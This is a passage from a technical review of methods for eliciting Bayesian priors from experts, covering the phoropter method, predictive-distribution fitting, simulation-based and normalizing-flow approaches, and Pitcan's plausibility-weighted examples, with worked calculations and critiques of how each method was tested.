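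The mode says nothing about how sure she is. The program therefore asks her roughly how many observations her experience is based on, and uses the answer as the effective sample size, M. The mode of a beta distribution is (a − 1)/(a + b − 2). With M equal to a + b and a mode of m, this gives

a = 1 + m(M − 2) and b = M − a

Suppose the surgeon's choices give a mode of 0.67. The table shows the priors she would get by answering 20 or 100, and what each prior would imply if only 20 of the next 50 patients recovered.

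| Stated number of observations | Prior | Standard deviation | Central 95 per cent of the prior | Posterior mean after 20 recoveries in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beta(13.1, 6.9) | 0.10 | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 100 | Beta(66.7, 33.3) | 0.05 | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.58 |

If the hospital wanted to keep the operation only when more than half of patients recover, the two priors would lead to opposite decisions. Yet the surgeon could have picked the same charts in both cases, because the charts determine the prior's location and she sets its width by typing in a number.

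Her effective sample size is hard to judge. She may have done 300 of these operations, but some were at another hospital, some used an older technique, and she remembers the bad outcomes better than the good ones, so the number could be as low as 20. Winkler's equivalent prior samples method also required experts to supply this number. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Graphical methods in prior elicitation*, Casement writes that both tools avoid relying on experts' ability to quantify their beliefs reliably. The 2018 tool does avoid this for the prior's mode, but it still relies on that ability for the width.

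### The Metropolis algorithm

*The phoropter method* (Casement and Kahle, 2022) uses the Metropolis algorithm to avoid needing the stated number. Statisticians use this algorithm to draw random values from a distribution p when they can readily calculate only the ratio of p at one value to p at another.

The algorithm starts at some value θ and proposes a new value θ′ by adding a random step, which is equally likely to go up or down. It accepts the proposal with probability

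α = min(1, p(θ′)/p(θ))

The sampler always moves to a proposed value that is at least as plausible as the current one, and it moves to a value a third as plausible one time in three. If it rejects the proposal, it records the current value again. In the long run, the resulting chain of values visits each region in proportion to its probability under p.

To see why, suppose p is three times as high at A as at B. The algorithm accepts every proposal to move from B to A, but only a third of the proposals to move from A to B. It is as likely to propose B when at A as to propose A when at B, so moves in the two directions balance only if the chain spends three times as long at A as at B, in proportion to p. Other acceptance rules also work, but according to *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021), Peskun proved in 1973 that this one is optimal.

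The algorithm is appealing for elicitation because it needs only ratios between values of p, not the height of p at any point. If an expert can supply those ratios, the algorithm can sample from her prior, and the spread of the sampled values shows how sure she is.

### One or two?

In Casement and Kahle's phoropter method, the expert compares pairs of charts, much as an optician's patient compares pairs of lenses through the instrument of that name. She begins by giving a typical result for a future dataset. In their example, she expects 67 successes out of 100, so the chain of θ values starts at 0.67. After some practice displays, the program proposes a new θ by adding a normally distributed step with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the current value, and shows her a chart for each value.

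The two charts use the same random numbers. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 100 imagined patients, and a patient recovers in a given chart if the number exceeds 1 − θ. When θ is 0.67, everyone with a number above 0.33 recovers. When θ is 0.72, patients with numbers between 0.28 and 0.33 also recover, which adds about five recoveries. If the charts used separate random numbers, the chart for 0.72 would show fewer recoveries than the chart for 0.67 about one time in five, which can't happen when the numbers are shared. For measurements, the expert sees the same histogram shifted or stretched.

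She then chooses one of five answers. If she says that the proposed chart is more likely than the current one, or that the two are equally likely, the program moves to the proposed value. The other three answers are that the current chart is more likely, with odds of 3, 25 or a million to one. The program then moves to the proposed value with a probability of 1/3, 1/25 or one in a million, respectively. Casement and Kahle limited the choice to these levels because they thought it implausible and cumbersome for an expert to state exact odds.

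The program sometimes moves at random to a value the surgeon considers less likely. If she judges the current chart to be three times as likely as the other, the program still moves to the other chart's value a third of the time and uses it in her next comparison. This lets the chain explore values she considers unlikely instead of settling on the mode.

The two priors in the table show how her answers could reveal her confidence. Suppose the current value is 0.67 and the program proposes 0.57. Under the prior worth 100 observations, 0.67 is 7.8 times as plausible as 0.57, but under the prior worth 20 it is only 1.5 times as plausible. A surgeon with the stronger prior should choose one of the higher odds and usually stay at 0.67, while a surgeon with the weaker prior should call the charts about equally likely and move to 0.57. Over many comparisons, the second surgeon's chain will range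 more widely, and the prior estimated from it will be wider.

In the app, the expert makes 100 choices, a number that Casement and Kahle call arbitrary. The program then uses maximum likelihood to find the a and b that make the recorded values most probable, and draws the resulting beta distribution. It can also plot the path of the chain and calculate the probability that θ lies between any two values. To judge whether the prior is right, the expert has to look at a density curve for θ, the parameter that the earlier charts didn't show.

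### A normal model with two unknowns

Measurements such as blood pressure usually need a normal model with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The expert gives a typical value and the largest value she considers reasonable. If these are 10 and 25, the chain starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a third of the difference.

The program then alternates between the two parameters. It proposes a new mean while holding the variance fixed, so the expert compares two histograms of the same width in different positions. It then proposes a new variance while holding the mean fixed, so she compares a narrower histogram with a wider one. Casement and Kahle change one parameter at a time because an expert might otherwise prefer the position of one histogram and the width of the other, and be unable to choose. The expert makes the full number of choices for each parameter. At ten seconds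 a choice, 100 choices for each would take over half an hour.

The program fits a normal-inverse-gamma prior, which has four hyperparameters. Two describe the expert's belief about σ². The other two, μ₀ and λ, describe her belief about the mean, which for a given σ² is normal with centre μ₀ and variance σ²/λ. So λ acts as an effective sample size for the mean, and she does not have to state it.

This prior also makes uncertainty about the mean grow with σ, so a consistent expert would have to accept larger shifts in position when the current histograms are wide. People may well do something like this, since a shift of 3 looks small beside a spread of 20, but they may not do it in the right proportion. The method does go further than the 2018 tool by having the expert judge variation between patients and uncertainty about their average separately, by comparing widths and then positions. An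 ordinary prediction for one patient mixes the two.

### Simulated experts

Restricting the answers to a few levels means the program no longer runs the exact Metropolis algorithm. Casement and Kahle used simulations to measure how much error this causes. Each simulated expert knew her own beliefs exactly. To create those beliefs, the program drew 100 observations from a known model and combined them with a nearly flat prior. For example, if the success probability was 0.67, she might see 67 successes in 100 trials, which gives a belief of Beta(68, 34). The program then ran the chain for 5,000 steps, calculating the true acceptance probability at each step and rounding it to the nearest permitted level. It then fitted a prior to the chain and compared it with the expert's belief.

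The measure of error was the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the area between their density curves:

δ = ½ ∫ |p(θ) − q(θ)| dθ

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between the surgeon's two possible priors, worth 20 and 100 observations, is more than 1/3.

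Casement and Kahle repeated the exercise 250 times for each of nine success probabilities, six rates for Poisson counts, and six means for normal measurements with known variance. They always included acceptance levels of 1 and one millionth, and searched for the best levels in between in steps of 0.02. The table gives the range of average distances across these parameter values.

| Model | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
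|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10.6 to 12.1% | 3.5 to 4.5% | 2.8 to 3.4% |
| Counts | 12.4 to 12.7% | 4.7 to 4.9% | 3.3 to 3.6% |
| Measurements, variance known | 12.4 to 12.5% | 4.4 to 4.6% | 2.8 to 3.0% |

With two levels, the program can only move or stay. Adding a third level removes more than half of the error, and adding a fourth removes most of the error an expert is likely to notice. For scale, a normal prior with the right centre would be about 11 per cent from the truth if its standard deviation were a quarter too large, and about 3 per cent if it were 6 per cent too large. The four levels chosen were 1, 0.34, 0.04 and a millionth, and the last three correspond to the app's odds of 3, 25 and a million.

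So the rounding is nearly harmless when the expert's judgements are perfect. But the simulated expert rounds in a way that people probably don't. Suppose an expert thinks the current chart is seven times as likely as the proposed one. Most people would choose odds of 3, because 7 is 2.3 times as large as 3, while 25 is 3.6 times as large as 7. The simulation turns odds of 7 into an acceptance probability of 0.14, which is closer to 0.04 than to 0.34, and so chooses odds of 25. The levels that worked best in the simulations might therefore not be the best ones for people.

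Casement and Kahle did not cover the normal model with two unknowns. They report only simulations for the phoropter method, with no human participants, and the article's declaration on ethics approval reads "Not applicable". They also describe no trial of their earlier tool with experts, either in the abstract of the 2018 paper or when they explain the tool again in 2022. In both papers they assume, but do not test, that experts find it easier to judge data than parameters.

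### A hundred choices instead of 5,000

The simulated chains had 5,000 steps, but a person using the app provides only 100. Those 100 steps give less information than 100 independent values would, because successive values in a chain are similar. Each step is small, and when the program rejects a proposal, it records the same value again.

Take the surgeon whose prior is worth 100 observations and has a standard deviation of 0.047. With steps of 0.05, the Metropolis algorithm would accept about two thirds of the proposals, and the correlation between one value and the next would be about 0.76. A standard approximation then gives the number of independent draws that would pin down the mean equally well:

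100 × (1 − 0.76)/(1 + 0.76) ≈ 14

With 14 draws, the mean of the fitted prior will typically differ from the true mean by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That error alone puts the fitted and true priors about 11 per cent apart, as much as the crudest rounding did in the simulations. Using four acceptance levels instead of two helps little in a chain as short as 100 choices.

The method works less well for a surgeon who knows less. If her prior is worth 20 observations, its standard deviation is 0.10, and steps of 0.05 take a long time to cross it. The correlation between neighbouring values rises to about 0.92, making 100 choices equivalent to only about four independent draws. The chain also tends to stop before it reaches the edges of her prior. On average, its values would show only about four fifths of the true variance, so the program would tend to overestimate her knowledge.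 The simulations could not reveal this problem because every simulated expert had seen 100 observations.

For counts, by contrast, the steps are too large. The step for a rate λ has a standard deviation of √λ, which is ten times the spread of a belief based on 100 observations. The algorithm would then accept about one proposal in eight, so 100 choices would produce about a dozen moves.

Casement and Kahle chose these steps as a compromise. Smaller steps would give the expert pairs of charts she could hardly tell apart, and larger ones would waste her time on charts she finds absurd. A program could do better by adjusting the steps as it estimates how wide her belief is, or by fitting the prior to the odds she gives. At present it uses her answer only to decide whether to move and then discards it, although an answer of 25 to 1 for a particular pair of values contains information about a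 and b even if the chain does not move.

### Odds of pictures and odds of parameters

The method also depends on an assumption that collecting more choices cannot make safe. When the surgeon says that one chart is three times as likely as another, the program infers that her prior density is three times as high at the first chart's θ as at the second's. Casement and Kahle acknowledge that an expert comparing two charts is really judging how likely the charts are. They assume that this judgement does not differ materially from the ratio of prior densities, and leave the theoretical link to future research.

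The difference can be large in extreme cases. Suppose a surgeon is certain that θ is exactly 0.67. She considers every other value impossible, so the program works correctly only if she answers "a million to one" whenever it proposes a move. If the current chart shows 67 recoveries and the proposed one shows 63, she knows that both are ordinary results for 100 patients when θ is 0.67. By the binomial formula, 67 recoveries are only about one and a half times as likely as 63. If she answers the question on the screen, she will say that the charts are about equally likely, and the program will move to a value that she considers impossible.

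An expert who judges the probability of the pictured data is generally giving the program her prediction instead of her belief about θ. If the charts showed exactly the expected number of recoveries, the chain would converge to a distribution with the larger variance of that prediction, and the prior would lose as much weight as it does when an analyst mistakes a prediction for a belief. With charts of 100 patients, even the surgeon who is certain would end up with a prior equivalent to only 99 observations. In practice, the recoveries shown would differ from the expected number by chance, which would widen the prior further.

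For a surgeon whose knowledge is worth 20 observations, the prior would be worth between 16 and 17, which hardly matters beside the other errors. Larger charts would reduce the loss. An analyst who was sure that the expert had judged the data could also undo the damage. If the fitted prior is worth M* observations, the original knowledge was worth

M = N M*/(N − 1 − M*)

For charts of 100 patients and a fitted prior worth 49.5, this gives 100. But if she was judging the values of θ behind the charts, 49.5 was already correct, and the adjustment would double her apparent knowledge. The analyst would need to know which she did, but can't tell from her answers.

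The method's instructions encourage the expert to judge the datasets themselves, because the program presents the charts as hypothetical future datasets and asks which is more likely to occur. The practice displays reinforce this by showing how much charts vary when θ stays the same. An expert who has learned this well will be more willing to call 63 and 67 equally likely, and less likely to supply the ratio the algorithm needs.

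In the normal model, the meaning of "more likely" isn't even clear. Stretching a set of 100 measurements by 10 per cent lowers the probability density of those exact values by a factor of more than 10,000, even for an expert who finds the two spreads equally plausible, because the values could have landed in more places. Nobody would judge a histogram by that density, and the probability of the bar heights falls far less. Still, the expert is supposed to ignore this fall altogether and compare only the spreads behind the histograms, which means judging a parameter even though the program shows pictures.

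### Errors in the odds

Suppose the surgeon does understand that she should compare values of θ. She still has to get the odds right, and systematic errors in them translate directly into errors in the width of the prior. If she tends to understate odds, saying 3 when her beliefs imply 9 and 5 when they imply 25, she is reporting the square root of the true ratio. The chain then samples from the square root of her prior, suitably rescaled. More generally, if she raises every ratio to the power k, a beta prior worth M observations comes out worth

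k(M − 2) + 2

With k equal to one half, an expert whose knowledge is worth 100 observations ends up with a prior worth 51. If she exaggerates by squaring the odds, the prior is worth 198. The mode is the same in both cases, so neither she nor the analyst would see anything wrong with the centre of the prior. The phoropter method replaces the direct question about sample size with 100 questions about odds, but consistently understating or exaggerating those odds affects the prior as much as giving a wrong sample size would.

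Asking only which picture is better, without odds, still has this difficulty. In *Probabilistic elicitation of expert knowledge through assessment of computer simulations* (2020), the expert says which of two simulations looks more realistic, and a statistical classifier uses her answers to estimate how her preference depends on the simulations' parameter values. The estimated odds approximate the ratio of the simulations' likelihoods under the two values. The program chooses the most informative pairs, usually comparing the value currently estimated to be best with the one whose estimate is most uncertain, which uses her time better than a random walk does. Falconer and colleagues add that the method, unlike the 2018 tool, does not force the prior into a convenient family such as the beta.

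But simple choices reveal how strongly someone prefers one value to another only through how consistently she chooses it, and consistency also depends on how careful she is. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied experts who choose between two candidate values directly, with no simulated data in between. They show that recovering the belief exactly requires knowing both the kind of noise in the expert's choices and its level. In their main model, she picks θ over θ′ with probability

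1/(1 + [p(θ′)/p(θ)]^(1/s))

where a larger s means noisier choices. Under this formula, a surgeon with a prior worth 20 observations and an s of 1 makes exactly the same choices, equally often, as one with the same mode, a prior worth 38 observations and an s of 2. No number of comparisons will tell them apart. The three researchers treat the noise as known, and they needed hundreds to thousands of comparisons to recover complex beliefs from simulated experts. A related technique from psychology lets people's choices themselves decide whether a chain moves, and, as *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) explains, it has to assume that they choose each option with a probability equal to its plausibility.

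Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) considers an expert who gives examples of a quantity and says how plausible each one is. Fitting the prior to these plausibilities works better than using the examples alone, as long as the random error in each reported plausibility stays below about 60 per cent of the true value. The expert doesn't need to know the true scale, because if she reports every plausibility at half or double its true value, the calculation can estimate that factor and remove it with almost no loss of accuracy.

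Because each answer in the phoropter method is a ratio, the same factor would cancel, but an exponent would not. To find out what exponent people use, researchers would have to give them beliefs of known strength, for instance by showing them 20 or 100 observations, and check whether the resulting priors differ by the right amount.

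## Computing a prior from stated predictions

The phoropter method leaves it unclear whether an expert is judging the charts or the parameter values behind them. The ambiguity disappears if she states her predictions in numbers. A program can then compute what any candidate prior predicts, including the effect of sampling variation, and search for the prior whose predictions come closest to hers. She has to attach probabilities to outcomes, but never has to think about a parameter.

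### Probabilities for ranges of outcomes

Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, divide the possible outcomes into non-overlapping ranges that together cover all of them. The expert gives the probability that the outcome will fall in each range. The analyst chooses the model and the family of priors beforehand, so only the hyperparameters, λ, remain to be chosen. For any λ, the program can calculate the probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on that the prior predictive distribution gives to the ranges.

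The expert's stated probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on, will rarely match any prior exactly. Hartmann and colleagues treat them as imprecise measurements that follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random sets of probabilities that add up to one:

f(p | α, λ) = Γ(α) / ∏ Γ(αPᵢ) × ∏ pᵢ^(αPᵢ − 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The expert's answers pᵢ equal the Pᵢ on average, and the larger α is, the closer they tend to be. The standard deviation of pᵢ is √(Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)/(α + 1)), so with an α of 100, an expert whose prior implies a probability of 0.6 will typically answer between 0.55 and 0.65. The program finds the λ and α that make her actual answers most probable.

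Suppose the hospital specialist considers ten future patients and three ranges: 0 or 1 responders, 2 to 4, and 5 or more. She gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. To keep the example small, suppose the analyst already knows that her prior is a beta distribution with a mean of 0.3, and only needs to find how many observations it is worth. For α = 100, the last column of the table shows how probable her answers are under each prior, relative to their probability under the prior worth 20 observations.

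| Worth of the prior | 0 or 1 | 2 to 4 | 5 or more | Relative likelihood of her answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 20 observations | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 40 observations | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Certain that θ is 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Her knowledge is equivalent to 20 observations, and the best fit is close to that, but her answers would be nearly as likely if her knowledge were equivalent to 40. Few people can tell whether they mean 60 or 70 per cent, yet if she had said 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, the program would have treated her as almost certain of θ.

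Hartmann and colleagues also use α to check whether the model can reproduce the expert's answers. With n ranges, its estimate is approximately

α ≈ (n − 1)/(2K), where K = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/pᵢ)

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. This check is nearly useless with only three ranges. The three probabilities must add up to one, so only two are free, and a beta prior with its two hyperparameters can fit most answers exactly and give an infinite α. With more ranges α becomes informative, but a low value may mean either that the expert was careless or that the model is wrong. The error model also assumes that the expert's mistakes average out. An expert who habitually puts too much probability in the middle range gets an overconfident prior, and α may still be high.

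Hartmann and colleagues argue that dividing the outcomes into more ranges should bring the estimates closer to the true hyperparameters, even though the expert answers only once. In a simulated example with a two-peaked prior, the estimates of six hyperparameters settled near their true values with about ten ranges. The argument requires that no two settings of the hyperparameters give the same predictions. That condition fails in the blood pressure example, where only the sum of σ² and s² affects the prediction for one patient.

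For regression, the expert gives probabilities for several kinds of patient, with ranges that can differ between kinds, and the program multiplies the likelihoods together. In simulations of a yes-or-no outcome, Hartmann and colleagues report accurate priors for up to five or six coefficients from about 15 kinds of patient. More seem necessary, because a joint normal prior for six coefficients has 27 hyperparameters and each kind of patient supplies only one free probability. At best, 15 answers could determine the 14 hyperparameters for four coefficients.

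### Five students and a growth curve

Hartmann and colleagues tried the method on five doctoral students of computer science, all with reasonable statistical knowledge. The subject was the height of boys and men, and the model was a growth curve published in 1978:

h(t) = h₁ − 2(h₁ − h*)/(exp[s₀(t − t*)] + exp[s₁(t − t*)])

Here h₁ is average adult height, t* is the age of the adolescent growth spurt, h* is average height at that age, and s₀ and s₁ are constants that shape the curve. The students first read a short text with typical heights, such as 45 to 55 cm at birth and 162 to 190 cm for most adult men. For ages 0, 2.5, 10 and 17.5, they then gave the heights that a male would fall below with probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. These were ordinary questions about quantiles, because the researchers fixed the probabilities and the students supplied the boundaries of the ranges.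 For comparison, the students also answered direct questions about each parameter.

The published curve has an adult height of 174.6 cm and a height at the spurt of 162.9 cm. The table gives the centres of the students' priors in centimetres, with standard deviations for adult height in brackets.

| Student | Adult height, from predictions | Adult height, asked directly | Height at spurt, from predictions | Height at spurt, asked directly |
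|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174.5 (0.9) | 176.2 (10.3) | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| 2 | 191.7 (2.1) | 172.7 (10.1) | 153.7 | 129.1 |
| 3 | 177.1 (1.9) | 174.6 (12.1) | 148.8 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 174.5 (under 0.1) | 50.5 (8.0) | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| 5 | 174.4 (1.0) | 159.7 (12.5) | 162.6 | 121.8 |

Predictions gave the better answer for all five students on height at the spurt, which few people think about. Direct questions did better for two of the five on adult height, which has a plain meaning. (The fourth student's 50.5 cm is the length of a newborn, so there was probably a misunderstanding.) These results fit the usual advice to ask about data when a parameter is hard to interpret.

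The widths are less reassuring, because at least two of the priors computed from predictions look too narrow. Student 2's prior puts the published adult height more than eight standard deviations from its centre, and student 4's fixes the average to within a millimetre or so. The direct answers look too wide, since their standard deviations of 8 to 12 cm look more like the variation in height between individual men than uncertainty about the average.

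Some of the agreement with the published curve may not come from the students. The curve has five parameters and the students described heights at only four ages, so many curves pass through their medians. Yet three of the computed heights at the spurt are within 3 mm of the published one. The search's starting values may have contributed to this closeness, and the three identical direct answers of 129.1 cm also suggest that not every figure reflects a separate judgement. Even if all the agreement came from the students, it would be evidence that their priors are accurate, not that they are valid.

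In interviews, all five students said they were more comfortable judging heights than parameters and more confident that the resulting prior matched their beliefs. This is encouraging, but the students were trained in computer science and already knew what a 90 per cent quantile is, so we cannot infer from the trial how a paediatric nurse would have managed.

### Searching by simulation

The Dirichlet method needs the probability of each range under every candidate prior, which can be awkward to compute. *Simulation-Based Prior Knowledge Elicitation for Parametric Bayesian Models* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2023) describes a method that needs little more than a model that can simulate data. The program starts with a prior whose hyperparameters are arbitrary, draws parameter values from it, and uses them to simulate data. It summarises the simulated data in the form the expert used, which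 may be quantiles, a histogram, or a mean and standard deviation. It then measures the gap between this summary and the expert's, changes the hyperparameters to reduce it, and simulates again until the gap stops shrinking.

The changes follow gradient descent, a method that moves each number in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose the specialist's median for the fall in blood pressure is 10, and the current prior has a mean m of 8, so that the simulated median is also 8. If the error is (m − 10)², its slope at 8 is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the program moves m to

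8 − 0.1 × (−4) = 8.4

The next step takes it to 8.72, and each further step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The program adjusts the prior's standard deviation s in the same way. To find the slopes, it writes each simulated parameter value as m + sz, where z is a random number that does not depend on the prior. It can then calculate how a slight change in m or s would shift each simulated result.

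To compare two sets of numbers, such as simulated and elicited quantiles, Bockting and colleagues use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. In the version they chose, its square is

2 × mean|x − y| − mean|x − x′| − mean|y − y′|

where x and x′ come from one set and y and y′ from the other. It compares the distances between the sets with the distances within them, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The total error is a weighted sum over all the expert's answers, and the program gives more weight to those on which it is making slow progress.

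Counts are hard to handle because they change in jumps and have no slope. The program replaces them with a smooth approximation that needs an upper limit. So in an example about the number of anti-discrimination laws in each American state, the analyst has to ask the expert for the largest number she would expect in any state.

Another method, by Manderson and Goudie, does not use slopes. Bockting and colleagues describe it as fitting a distribution to the expert's quantiles and then using Bayesian optimisation, which tries out settings and uses the results to choose which to try next. This kind of search slows down badly as the number of hyperparameters grows, and Pitcan reports that Manderson and Goudie say it may not find the best prior in any finite time. Because several priors may fit the same answers, they also add a term that favours more spread-out priors.

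### When the expert is a program

Bockting and colleagues tested their method on simulated experts in four case studies. In each, they picked a true prior, simulated the answers of an "ideal expert" who holds exactly that prior, and checked whether the program could recover the prior from the answers. The models covered judgements of whether statements are true, deaths after breast cancer surgery, the state laws, and reaction times during nine nights of too little sleep. The program closely recovered the true hyperparameters in all four, including all 13 in the first.

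Recovering the simulated expert's prior shows that the questions contained enough information to determine the prior within the chosen family, and that the search could find it. If the program had failed with perfect answers, there would have been no point in trying it on people. But the simulated expert uses the analyst's model, holds a prior from the analyst's family and reports every quantile without human error, so the result cannot show whether a real expert could answer the questions, or how slightly wrong answers would affect the prior.

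In the breast cancer study, the predictor is the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer. The ideal expert thinks that about 37.5 per cent of patients with no such nodes die within five years, and her uncertainty about that rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If she predicts the number of deaths among 100 such patients, chance alone gives her prediction a standard deviation of 4.8 deaths, and her uncertainty about the rate raises it only to 5.0. A program can detect that 4 per cent difference in simulated answers, but a surgeon who rounds her quantiles to whole patients would erase it.

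The expert also has to answer many questions. For every quantity except those described by a histogram or by a mean and standard deviation, the ideal expert gives nine quantiles, from 10 to 90 per cent. In the breast cancer study, the expert gives these at seven different numbers of nodes, which makes 63 answers to determine four hyperparameters. Bockting and colleagues chose this many so that missing information could not explain a failure. They acknowledge that real experts have limited time and knowledge, and they name testing the method with them as an important next step.

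Simulated experts are perhaps most useful for testing the planned questions before an interview. The analyst can change one hyperparameter at a time and see whether the simulated expert's answers change. If none do, those questions cannot elicit that part of the prior from any expert, and the analyst needs another question.

### Priors on several parameters at once

The first version of the method requires the analyst to choose a family for each parameter's prior, and its case studies mostly treat the parameters as independent. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) removes both restrictions by using a normalizing flow, which takes draws from a simple distribution, such as independent normal variables, and passes them through a chain of reversible functions that stretch and shift them. With enough functions,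 the resulting distribution can take almost any shape, including skewed and correlated ones. Neural networks control the stretching and shifting, and gradient descent adjusts their weights instead of a few hyperparameters.

There are more than 200,000 of these weights, so the expert's answers have to constrain a very flexible prior. Bockting and colleagues ran four simulation studies, again with simulated experts, and repeated each 30 times from different random starting points. In a regression with one predictor, where the outcome was the number of successes in 30 trials, the runs agreed well. The other three studies compared the averages of three groups. Every run in these studies reproduced the expert's answers closely, but the priors for the differences between groups varied noticeably from run to run. The researchers suggest showing the candidate priors to the expert, removing any she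 finds unreasonable, and averaging the rest.

The simulated expert in all four studies supplied more than predictions. In the three-group studies, the input included quantiles for R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, because predictions for the groups alone do not separate uncertainty about the parameters from variation in the data. All four studies also used the exact correlation between each pair of parameters, which Bockting and colleagues concede one cannot reasonably demand from an expert in most cases. The flow reproduced the correct pattern of correlations, which shows that the program could use this information, but not that anyone could supply it. Garthwaite and Dickey's method obtains a correlation indirectly, by asking where the expert could predict best, but it works only for certain regression models.

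The 2025 *elicito* package implements both versions in Python. The analyst writes the model as a short program, lists the quantities to ask about, and enters the expert's answers as numbers. The package then fits the prior and plots how well the prior's predictions match the answers. It is used only after the interview, so the analyst still has to decide how to word the questions and how to explain a quartile.

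Bockting and Bürkner demonstrate the method on three groups, using quartiles they supplied themselves (0.64, 1.22 and 1.89 for the first group). Together with the quartiles of R², this gives 12 numbers for seven hyperparameters. Five runs from different starting points produced nearly the same prior, apart from some trouble with one standard deviation. When they replaced the fixed families with a flow and assumed that the parameters are uncorrelated, the five runs still matched every answer and agreed on where the priors were centred, but differed substantially in how wide the priors were. As with the 2018 chart tool, the predictions determined the prior's location but not its strength. The expert set the strength in that tool, whereas here it depended on where the search started.

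### Examples with a plausibility for each

An expert might find it easier to give examples than quantiles. In Pitcan's approach, she names possible values x₁, x₂ and so on, and gives each a plausibility zᵢ. The program then chooses the distribution whose density p comes closest to her plausibilities, by minimising

Σ [p(xᵢ) − zᵢ]²

If the examples shown to the expert are values of a parameter, her responses give the prior directly. If they are future observations, her responses give the distribution of her predictions, and the analyst still has to find a prior that implies it.

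The threshold of about 60 per cent error, above which the plausibilities do more harm than good, comes from a simple model of how people misreport densities. Pitcan assumes that each report equals the true density multiplied by 1 + σξ, where ξ is a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. A σ of 0.6 therefore means that a typical report is wrong by 60 per cent. Suppose her belief is normal with a known standard deviation of 1, and she gives n examples. If the examples are random draws from her belief, an estimate of its centre from the examples alone has a variance of 1/n. With the plausibilities, the variance is about 2.4σ²/n. The two are equal when

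σ = 1/√2.4 ≈ 0.64

For the beta family that Pitcan studied, the threshold is 0.66. In simulations with 30 examples, the thresholds were 0.58 and 0.65.

People probably don't produce random draws. Someone who has just offered 30 as an example is unlikely to offer 31 next, so Pitcan expects the examples to be more spread out than random draws would be. This should help, since spreading the examples evenly over a suitable range in the simulations reduced the squared error by about 31 per cent for the normal family and 13 per cent for the beta. It also makes the plausibilities essential, because spread-out examples alone don't show which values the expert thinks most likely.

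No public dataset records people's plausibilities for a belief whose true shape is known. Pitcan therefore used a related task, in which people estimate the number of deaths a year from each of up to 41 causes. Eleven datasets from eight studies, published between 1978 and 2020, contain such estimates, averaged over groups of 39 to 85 participants. The typical error ranged from 79 to 197 per cent, so all eleven were above the threshold. On that evidence, an analyst would do better to ignore the plausibilities and use only the examples.

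Those errors remained after Pitcan corrected for a strong systematic bias: people overestimate rare causes of death relative to common ones. In the median dataset, a cause ten times as common as another received an estimate only about three times as high, which corresponds to raising the true ratio to the power 0.48. As with understated odds in the phoropter method, a distortion of this size would roughly halve the worth of a beta prior.

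Pitcan regards the calibration as an upper limit on the error, since recalling death rates that differ by a factor of 100,000 is probably harder than judging which of two values better fits one's own belief. That seems fair, but the datasets contain group averages, and individuals make larger errors than groups do.

Pitcan then gave simulated experts these human faults, which makes the test far more informative than one with ideal experts. For a normal belief, the estimated centre remained unbiased, because the distortion widens a symmetrical distribution equally on both sides. But with errors of 100 per cent, the estimate came within a quarter of a standard deviation of the true value in only 25 per cent of cases with eight examples. With 80 examples, more than most experts would have the patience to give, it did so in 72 per cent. For the beta family, the fit was biased and succeeded only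 about a third of the time, no matter how many examples the expert gave.

### Probabilities remain in the questions

Hartmann and colleagues justify asking about data by writing, "what is an expert if they do not understand their own data?" But an expert can understand her data well and still be unable to say which value the next observation has a 10 per cent chance of falling below. The table shows what was asked for in some of these demonstrations and where the answers came from.

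| Demonstration | What the expert states | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, growth curve | 20 quantiles of height | Five doctoral students |
| Bockting and colleagues, breast cancer | 63 quantiles of the number of deaths | Simulated expert |
| Bockting and colleagues, joint prior for three groups | 20 quantiles, including five for R², and six correlations between parameters | Simulated expert |
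| Bockting and Bürkner, first example | 12 quartiles, including three for R² | Numbers supplied for the demonstration |
| Pitcan | Examples and their plausibilities | Simulated experts |

With most of these questions, the expert doesn't need to learn what a regression slope or a growth constant is. This may save a lot of explanation when the model is complicated, and the same questions can be used for several models. Experts still have to be taught about quantiles, however, which is a large part of SHELF's training. Hartmann and colleagues adapted SHELF's interface so that experts can instead place chips over ranges of outcomes. This is easier to explain, but each chip still represents a probability.

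A facilitator could instead ask for frequencies, such as how many of 100 ten-year-old boys are shorter than 130 cm, which a school nurse could answer without training. But she would probably picture a typical group of boys, so her answer would reflect how much boys differ from each other and not how unsure she is of their average height. The program would treat her frequencies as a full prediction that includes both kinds of uncertainty, and return a prior that is too confident. To avoid that, the facilitator would have to explain the difference between the two, which is harder to teach than a quartile. Users of a tool called PriorWeaver build a dataset instead of stating frequencies or quantiles.

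## A controlled comparison of building data and drawing parameters

*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for researchers who know their subject and ordinary statistics but have never done a Bayesian analysis. The expert and the analyst are therefore the same person. Users make up rows of data, each describing one imaginary person, until the dataset matches what they know about the world. The program then fits a statistical model to the dataset and turns the estimates into priors. The paper also reports an experiment in which 17 people used both PriorWeaver and a tool for drawing priors on parameters.

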